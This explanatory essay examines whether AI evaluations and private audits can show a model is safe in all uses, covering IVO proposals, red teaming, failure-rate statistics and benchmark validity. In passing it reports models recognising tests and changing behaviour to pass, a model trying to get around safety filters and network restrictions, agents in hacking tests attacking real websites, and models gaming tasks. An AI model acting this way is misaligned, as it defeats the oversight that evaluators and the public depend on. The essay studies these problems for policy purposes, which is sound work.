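# Can AI evaluations show that a model is safe wherever it is used?

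## Private audits of AI and the question they raise

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. In an AI audit, an outside party examines a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. An audit may include evaluations. Companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, at first tested them with their own staff and later brought in outside groups on terms that each company negotiates. Lawmakers now want private auditors to vouch for these models, and under some schemes the auditor's findings would affect how courts treat the developer.

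Independent evaluation of AI has broad support. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law setting standards for private AI verifiers and another creating a registry of them. That month more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favor of standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). These moves followed a run of incidents in which AI agents, during tests of their hacking ability, attacked real business and government websites. Few people in the debate still defend leaving the checking to developers alone. The disagreement is over what conclusions a good result would justify, because a model is tested in particular settings and then used in a great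 many others.

### The proposal for independent verification

In the leading American proposal, the private checkers are independent verification organizations, or IVOs. A government first decides which outcomes it wants, for instance that a model should not help amateurs make biological weapons, but doesn't prescribe how to achieve them. It then licenses several IVOs. A developer goes to one of them, which examines the developer's systems using its own methods and certifies them if they meet the government's standard. An IVO that does the job badly can lose its license.

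*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) develops a scheme in which governments require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which can write rules, monitor compliance and collect fines. Companies may choose among regulators and switch between them. To keep its license, each regulator must show the government that its approach achieves the required outcome, so regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, introduced the general scheme in her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. She and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic first applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint, and they published an updated version of *Regulatory Markets* in a law journal in 2026.

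*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed making participation voluntary instead of compulsory. Developers that opted in would gain protection from tort liability (civil suits over harm) when customers misuse their models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned his version into model legislation. In an early outline by Fathom, a state attorney general would license the private bodies, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificate would give a developer a defense in injury and property suits unless the developer had acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. By June 2026, Fathom wanted participation to be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic and voluntary for lesser harms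 to people and property, according to its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Virginia has ordered a study of the IVO approach, Connecticut has authorized a pilot, and California has created a voluntary IVO tier. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs.

Supporters argue against self-assessment mostly by pointing to how other industries work. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that Boeing would not be the only party to decide whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, and that drug companies do not have the last word on their own clinical trials. Hadfield and Clark also raise a problem of legitimacy, which they call the democratic deficit. For example, engineers on an international standards committee have published statistical metrics for bias in AI systems, but elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries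 and regulators who answer to the public decide what counts as discrimination.

The argument against direct regulation is that legislatures and agencies struggle to translate legal aims into technical requirements before the technology moves on, a problem Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit. Ball gives the example of rules that lawmakers wrote for models above certain thresholds. Developers then began producing "reasoning" models through a further stage of training, and many of the thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A licensed private body could revise its methods in weeks, while a legislature might need years.

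All of this concerns who should do the checking, and does much less to show that adequate methods exist. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this, and expect competition to draw investment into what they call regulatory technology. One of the IVO model's developers at Fathom conceded in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs."

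How much this gap matters depends on the harm. For self-driving cars, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could set a threshold for accident rates and track whether the cars under a given regulator exceed it. Counting attacks would be an unacceptable way to assess a verifier of biological risk, so in their worked example on bioweapons, a government expert group licenses companies that specialize in attacking models to find weaknesses. The group asks whether a company's work warrants high confidence that state-of-the-art attackers could not use the model to make certain toxins more easily than before. Hadfield and Clark leave the experts to define "high confidence," "not vulnerable" and "state-of-the-art." For the gravest harms, then, the scheme relies on test results instead of outcomes, so it can be no better than the tests.

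### The worry about false confidence

Critics fear that an audit could leave people less careful than they would have been without one. An accountant can check figures against existing invoices and bank records, but a safety certificate concerns what a model will do later, for users and in tasks that nobody has listed. Hadfield and Clark themselves write that AI designers release tools they "cannot possibly test and validate in all uses." Even if the tests don't support the certificate's conclusion, a hospital may rely on it and skip its own checks, or a court may conclude from it that the developer took due care. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most consequential sources of risk and do more to protect AI companies than people. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide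 a false sense of safety* that competition will lead verifiers to favor speed and low cost, but the tests would have the same limits even if every auditor were incorruptible.

Professional evaluators share much of this doubt. In September 2026, Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who works on AI evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Widening the scope from a model alone to a full system, and then to several systems acting together, adds sources of variance at each step. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

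Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the AI research nonprofit Transluce and chair of an industry group for evaluators, was more measured. He said there is no single answer to whether a set of evaluations is sufficient, since it depends on how powerful the model is, what people use it for and who gets access. He also holds that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. These views are compatible, because the best available evidence can still be too weak to settle a question, and a developer would know even less without it.

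### How evaluators test a model

The simplest evaluation is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a developer to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In sampling, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A model that gave forbidden answers to 25 of 500 questions would therefore pass. Question sets appeal to regulators because they are cheap and easy to repeat, but the score covers only the questions that somebody thought of in advance, as they were worded.

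In red teaming, testers work without a fixed list. They act as attackers and try whatever they think might make the model produce harmful output despite its safeguards (the refusals and filters meant to block it). People devise some of these attacks by hand and automate others. For example, researchers have trained models to generate strings of apparently meaningless characters that, when added to a request, get past the safeguards of public chatbots. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists. When testers find none, they have shown only that their own attempts did not work, and how reassuring that is depends on how good the attempts were.

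In agent tasks, evaluators give the model a goal and a computer environment and let it act over many steps. They also provide a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to continue from one step to the next. A hacking test might require the model to find a weakness in a practice network, exploit it and reach a protected file. Such tasks are closer to real work than exam questions are, but the results depend on the scaffold and the computing budget as well as the model.

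Trials with human users measure what people achieve with the model's help. Researchers typically split volunteers into two groups, give one the model and the other ordinary resources such as a search engine, and set both the same task. The difference between the groups' results is the model's "uplift." Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons criterion concerns this increase over what attackers could already do, so question sets and red-team exercises measure it only indirectly. Human trials are slow and expensive, and researchers have to replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones.

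The last kind of test examines conduct, meaning whether the model lies, cheats or does things nobody assigned to it, whatever its abilities. Findings about ability and findings about conduct call for different responses. A developer that finds dangerous skill in biology may make the model decline certain requests from the general public, while one that finds lying may disclose it or postpone the release. Conduct tests can also produce reassuring results. Mallen told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task.

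### Evaluation, audit, verification and certification

NPR's reporters also count reviews of a company's safety protocols as evaluations. It is clearer to call these reviews audits, because they can be done without running the model. An opinion article on a new Illinois law, The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), observes that large accounting firms know how to audit an organization against a written framework of controls, while specialized AI laboratories test models and do not attest to compliance. The Illinois audit is the kind accounting firms do. An outsider checks each year whether the company did what its safety plan promised, so a company could pass by following a weak plan.

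An audit also needs a standard to audit against. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded a nonprofit in January 2026 partly to help write such standards (Fortune, 2026).

Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true or a particular requirement is met, but people in this debate use the word for two quite different checks. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors, who verify safety protocols and legal compliance, to financial accounting firms. Fathom wants IVOs to examine the models themselves, using their own tools, and verify that a system poses no threat of catastrophic harm. It compares this to an independent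 crash test. Fathom's check is meant to establish far more than the first kind, and would require much stronger evidence from the tests.

Certification is the formal declaration that follows a successful check, and customers, insurers or courts may rely on it. An evaluation report can record which model was tested, with which tools and over how many days, and what answers it gave. A certificate usually gives only a yes or a no, so these conditions tend to be left out.

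### From a passed audit to a safe model

Suppose a licensed verifier puts a chatbot through a set of biology questions and two weeks of red teaming, finds no serious help toward a weapon, and issues a certificate. A buyer who concludes that the model is safe in this respect wherever people use it relies on six premises:

1. The test measures the hazard it names. Scores on written biology questions have to track the ability to help someone make a weapon, and not just the ability to pass biology exams.
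2. The settings tested represent the settings of use. If the testers typed short requests in English, the result has to hold for people who write in other languages, talk to the model for hours or connect it to laboratory software.
3. The search for danger was strong enough. Two weeks without a successful attack mean little if a determined attacker would spend six months, or would know tricks the testers did not.
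4. The model behaves the same when tested. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models recognizing a test and changing their behavior in order to pass.
5. The system tested is the system used. Ball notes that developers already update models' weights (the numbers that training sets) almost weekly, and they can change filters and tools as well.
6. The auditor can see and report a failure. Someone has to have enough access and time to notice the problem, and the freedom to tell people who can act on it.

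The broad conclusion requires all six premises to be true. If a buyer gave each premise a 90 percent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all six are true would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because a premise can be partly true and the premises are related. For example, a model that can recognize a test may also defeat the search for danger.

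If a premise fails, the buyer still has a narrower finding, that in these settings the system did not give the testers the help they were looking for, despite this much effort on their part. The failed premise does not show that the model is dangerous. The narrower finding may be enough for a company that wants to use the chatbot much as the testers did, but not for a state that means to protect the developer from lawsuits over every other use.

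## What a claim of safety says, and how much testing it needs

A verifier who certifies that a chatbot is safe from giving help with weapons could mean at least four things:

1. The testers found no failure. They looked for harmful help and didn't get any.
2. The failure rate is below a bound on the tested inputs. Of requests like those the testers sent, fewer than one in a thousand, say, would get a harmful answer.
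3. The failure rate is below a bound in one named use. When students at a particular university use the chatbot through its website, with the filters on, fewer than one request in a thousand would get a harmful answer.
4. The risk is acceptable in every foreseeable use, whoever the users are and whatever languages and tools they work with.

Testers can show from their own records that they found no failure, but this can be true even if they tested carelessly. Setting an upper limit on how often the model fails on the kind of inputs tested requires some statistics. Extending that limit to a named use also requires tests that resemble that use. Anyone who calls the risk acceptable everywhere must cover all the other uses and also decide how much harm is tolerable given the benefits, which no test can settle.

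A proper safety claim states that the risk of a named harm is below a stated level for a named system under named conditions. "We found no failure" is not such a claim because it gives no level. Even a sound bound on the average failure rate doesn't show how failures are distributed. A chatbot that fails once in a thousand uses overall might fail every time for a group of users who account for a thousandth of its traffic.

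### What Anthropic claims for Claude Opus 5.5

Developers often make several of these claims side by side. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, safeguards and test results. In the executive summary of the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic claims that testers found no failure: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.

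Anthropic also reports results on fixed sets of harmful requests. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. These are rates measured on the tested requests, and anyone who knows how many requests Anthropic sent can calculate bounds from them.

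Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, gives a better example of a rate in a named use. When Anthropic monitored the model's work inside the company, it caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). If the same rate held for a billion outside uses a day, there could be up to 100,000 such attempts. But outside users have different tasks and tools, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

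Many of the reassuring statements about Opus 5.5 are comparisons, which fit none of the four claims. In one evaluation, the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85 percent less often than Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A buyer would also want to know the actual failure rates, because an 85 percent cut could be a drop from 10 percent to 1.5 percent or from 0.01 percent to 0.0015 percent.

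The broadest statement in the executive summary is Anthropic's overall assessment that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low." Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The statement specifies a harm and a system, and it comes close to a claim about every foreseeable use. But it doesn't cover lesser harms or harm by people who misuse a model that is working as intended. The summary also gives no number for "low," which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

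The rating has risen over time. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 put the risk at "very low but not negligible," and in July 2026 the company still rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. By 1 September the rating was "low rather than very low," according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about how models had behaved during tests of their hacking ability.

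Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated behavioral audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5 had the best results of any Anthropic model when it came out, and Opus 5.5 then scored higher still, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). So the newer model has better scores but a worse risk rating. I think these are consistent, since the incidents gave Anthropic reason to trust its tests less, but nobody could have worked out the rating from the scores alone.

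Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, gives the reasoning behind "low" and grades its main claims in words. For example, it says models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior without anyone knowing is "very unlikely." Anthropic supports the second judgment with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each line alone supports only a grade of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." Weak lines of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they don't share a flaw. But Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several lines at once. It also acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in particular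 contexts and be harder to find than it expects.

Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It had ten business days of access and tested the model's abilities on five tasks. METR states that its summary does not attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, so its work does not independently confirm the "low" rating for misalignment.

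Anthropic does not present any of this as proof that every use is safe. Help Net Security reports that the company acknowledges current evaluations cannot identify every failure before deployment. To release the model, Anthropic still had to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and it based that judgment only partly on test results.

### The rule of three

How much can a clean test result establish? Suppose a model has some fixed probability *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound, look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

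(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a model passes every test, statisticians can estimate an upper bound on its failure rate by dividing three by the number of tests, a method called the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3 percent. If the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would have no failures.

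Even a failure rate within this bound can mean many failures when a model is widely used. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3 percent means three million failures daily. The model may well fail far less often, or never, but 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out that rate.

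The behavioral audit of Opus 5.5 had roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. If the scenarios were a random sample of real use and a behavior appeared in none of them, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.15 percent.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. Small samples give especially weak bounds. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40 when asked to cut the loading times of a web app. The observed failure rate was 2.5 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 11 percent.

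To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. This is affordable for short exchanges. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three million exchanges, each with 500 tokens in and 1,000 out, would cost about $66,000, although someone would also have to judge three million answers.

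Long tasks are harder to test in large numbers. One early tester left Opus 5.5 working on a set of code repositories for more than 18 hours. Three million runs of that length, one after another, would take over 6,000 years, and even 1,000 would take about two years. A developer can run many copies at once, but it has to pay for all of them and build a realistic environment for each. The bounds are therefore likely to be weakest for the long, autonomous work that companies now sell these models to do.

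### When some uses go untested

So far the calculation has assumed that the tests cover every kind of use. Suppose instead that 5 percent of use lies outside the tested settings, perhaps because it is in a language the testers did not try. The clean tests put a bound of 0.3 percent on failures in the other 95 percent of use. For the remaining 5 percent they give no bound at all, so the only guarantee is that the failure rate can't exceed 100 percent. The bound on overall failure is:

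0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.3%

Further testing in the settings already covered hardly changes this:

| Clean tests | Bound if tests cover all use | Bound if 5% of use is untested | Failures allowed in a billion uses, with 5% untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.285% | 52.9 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.029% | 50.3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 5.0003% | 50.0 million |

A defender of testing can fairly object that nobody expects a model to fail every time in an untested setting. The same network is answering, and good behavior in English probably carries over to Danish to some extent. If the failure rate in the untested 5 percent were at most ten times the tested bound, or 3 percent, the overall bound would be only about 0.44 percent. That may be a sensible assumption, but the thousand tests did nothing to establish it. An auditor who relies on it should state it and give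 the evidence for it. (Which settings evaluators actually leave out is a question for a later section.)

Spreading the same number of tests over more settings also weakens the bound for each one. If a tester divides 1,000 clean tests equally among 20 settings, each setting gets 50, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6 percent. To be 95 percent confident that all 20 bounds hold at once, the tester has to loosen each to about 11 percent, because any of the 20 could be wrong by chance. A claim about every foreseeable use needs such a bound for each setting, and the list of settings has no obvious end.

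### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of each of 100 attacks. If all the versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has something closer to 100 trials than 1,000, and the bound is nearer 3 percent than 0.3 percent. A similar problem arises when a developer trains a model until it passes the prompts it had failed, then reruns the same set. The result will be clean, but the prompts are no longer a fresh sample.

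Failures in real use can also be linked. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people can copy it the same day. The average failure rate over a month can therefore be low even if many failures happen in a single afternoon.

The trials also have to be a random sample of real use, and evaluators rarely have one. They write prompts themselves or have a model generate them, and often make them harder than ordinary requests. Anthropic's recent alignment tests, for instance, include impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. Harder prompts can strengthen the case for safety, since a model that behaves well under unusual pressure will probably behave well in ordinary use, but only for the kinds of pressure the testers thought of. Attackers look for a request that works and then keep using it, so a developer can learn little about attacks from an average over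 typical requests.

Finally, the tester has to recognize failures. If the grader (a person or another model) catches only a fraction *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). If a grader that catches half of all failures finds none in 1,000 tests, the bound doubles to 0.6 percent. If the grader catches one in ten, the bound is 3 percent. The grader may be unable to detect some failures, such as plausible but subtly wrong advice, and the tests give no bound on how often those occur.

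False alarms matter when the target failure rate is very low. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would raise about 3,000 false alarms in three million tests. People would have to check every flagged answer, because a single real failure among them would change the bound on the failure rate.

### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted their earlier work on the subject. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about three billion hours of failure-free operation, or roughly 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

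In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish such levels. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, still required excessive testing.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that combining several imperfect parts does not avoid the need to measure very rare failures, because experiments cannot justify the assumption that the parts fail independently at such low rates. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. To check that they are independent,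 engineers would have to measure how often both fail together, which is the tiny rate they were trying to avoid measuring.

The same objection applies to layered safeguards in AI. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in a thousand, and a separate filter misses one in a thousand. The combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently, and a request in an obscure code might get past both for the same reason. If one dangerous request in 10,000 does so, the combined failure rate is at least a hundred times higher than one in a million.

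Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argued, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that it is often impossible to demonstrate that a system meets the most demanding requirements, even where engineers might be able to build one that does. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, a clean test record gives little assurance. Suppose a tester starts with no view about the failure rate, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *m* trials will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 1,000 will be clean is only about a half, and the chance that the next billion will be clean is about one in a million.

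A tester with good reasons to expect very few failures could be much more confident that the model is safe, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons. They might include knowledge of how the system works, or evidence that a particular kind of failure is physically impossible. Developers can combine such evidence with test results in a structured argument called a safety case, whose strength depends on the other evidence as well as the number of tests.

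Statistical testing is still useful. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, writes that engineers can scientifically justify claims of "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. He adds that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical class of systems, while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

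How much testing an AI product needs depends largely on the harm it could do. A shop that can tolerate one wrong answer in a hundred from its customer-service chatbot needs only about 300 tests with no wrong answers, on a fair sample of its customers' questions. A few hundred tests would be far too few for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison than avionics, because they too meet situations that nobody listed in advance. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), estimates that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability, depending on what the developer wants to show. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that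 its cars are no worse. A hundred cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars go on sale. They called for new methods of testing and for regulations that can adapt. Car makers can use human drivers as a benchmark. Many of the harms that worry AI evaluators have no comparable benchmark, so a verifier would have to choose a target before it could calculate how many tests it needs.

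### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A serious objection is that testers can learn from more than the number of failures. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast rare failures from a much smaller sample that contains none.

An ordinary test records only whether the model passed or failed. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal almost every time may occasionally get a harmful answer. The chance of a harmful answer is the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or can calculate directly how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a hundred is much more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion, but both may pass an ordinary test.

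The forecast concentrates on the most dangerous prompts. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which hydrologists estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test set, and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*).
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Under fairly general conditions, the points should lie close to a straight line.
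3. Extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be among 10,000 or 100,000.

For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 percent have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1 percent have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). From the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.8 for the worst in 100,000 and 1.2 for the worst in a million. That last prompt would work about one time in 15, yet a tester who ran each of the original 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

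To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts, then compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all of which are now old.

Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true risk from the worst prompt. Across all settings, the share was 72 percent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical method. If the 72 percent and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small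 that even a miss this large made little absolute difference, but a regulator would still want to know about it.

Underestimates of risk are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. They also forecast how often prompts would pass a given level of danger when none in the test set had. Their average error on those forecasts was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4 for the simpler method.

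Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. It was also fairly good at predicting when models given different standing instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers acknowledge that those answers might not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

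They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

This improves on counting failures because a tester can act on a warning before anyone is harmed. But it doesn't give a guarantee. The rule of three holds for any failure rate as long as its assumptions do, while the forecast also requires the line to stay straight beyond the data. The line is based on only ten points, so it can change noticeably with the choice of test set. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a forecast across six orders of magnitude.

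The forecast also requires the test prompts and the real ones to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. Their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, although real attackers may. They suggest that developers build test sets from past usage or small trial releases, and keep updating the forecast once the model is in use. That would help with familiar kinds of use, but people may use a more capable model in ways that no earlier log contains. If 5 percent of use comes from outside the sampled settings, the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample give no information about how dangerous the worst prompt in that 5 percent will be.

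## Whether a test measures what its name says

Before testers can count failures, they have to decide what a failure is. If a "harmlessness" test counts the wrong things, three million trials without a failure will put a very tight bound on the rate of those things, but not on the rate of harm.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property in its name, which psychologists call the construct. Reliability is the degree to which the test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Measuring people's heads with a tape gives nearly the same figures every time, but it doesn't measure their intelligence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, can likewise keep reproducing its score while leaving out much of the property it is supposed to measure.

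### From "harmless" to a number

A safety score results from a series of decisions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe these decisions in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, using a framework from the social sciences. Researchers start with everything people might mean by a word like "harmlessness" and narrow it to an explicit definition. They then build an instrument, such as a set of prompts with grading rules, and apply it to get scores. Errors can enter at each step.

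A safety test first needs a definition of harm. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) points out that safety tests are harder to make reliable than tests of ability, because people disagree about what counts as harm and the answer often depends on context. A common definition treats a model as harmless if it refuses dangerous requests. This leaves out the harm done by bad answers to innocent questions, such as a wrong drug dose, and gives full marks to a model that refuses everything.

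Next, the designers choose the items. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined how 81 models responded to 398 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Of these requests, 100 are for copyrighted text and only 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that helped with all 56 and refused everything else would pass 86 percent of the items, which is higher than the average pass rate of 67 percent.

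On HELM Safety, the Stanford leaderboard that supplied the data, two language models then grade each answer on a five-point scale, and the leaderboard averages their ratings. If both models make the same mistake, averaging won't remove it.

HELM Safety averages HarmBench and four other benchmarks into one score. On three of these, the average pass rate for dangerous requests is between 92 and 94 percent, so they barely distinguish the models.

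Stewart and colleagues also tested whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. If it does, the strength of that tendency in each model and the difficulty of each request should be enough to predict the results. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Their best statistical model with a single trait assigned the hidden results a geometric mean probability of about 72 percent. This rose to about 77 percent with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

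The improvement is modest but much larger than the variation between repeated runs. It implies that two models with the same HarmBench score can be dangerous in different ways. An auditor who cares about weapons could look only at the weapons items, but by the rule of three, a model with no failures on 56 items could still have a failure rate of about 5 percent.

### The case for an evaluation science

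*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing does not yet have the features of a science. Scientists derive testable hypotheses from theories, use instruments whose results are consistent and hold beyond the experiment, and refine both the theories and the instruments over time. AI researchers instead produce fixed benchmarks quickly and expect them to be much less useful within months. By December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with a system.

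Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from older safety fields. The first is to measure real-world risks and keep checking after release. For example, after the Covid vaccination campaign began, a database of reported side effects helped researchers discover heart inflammation in some recipients, which led to a warning and a different dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

They also want researchers to keep revising what they measure. The car industry first focused on drivers' mistakes, then began to measure "crashworthiness," which in Europe grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The concept of "misinformation" needs similar revision. Testers can judge from a model's output whether a statement is accurate, but they need studies with people to learn whether anyone would believe it, and studies of the wider system to learn how it would spread.

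The third lesson is to pay for institutions like the Food and Drug Administration, which can run long and expensive tests. Testing 30 models once in 2022 with HELM, the broader test suite behind the Stanford leaderboard, took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

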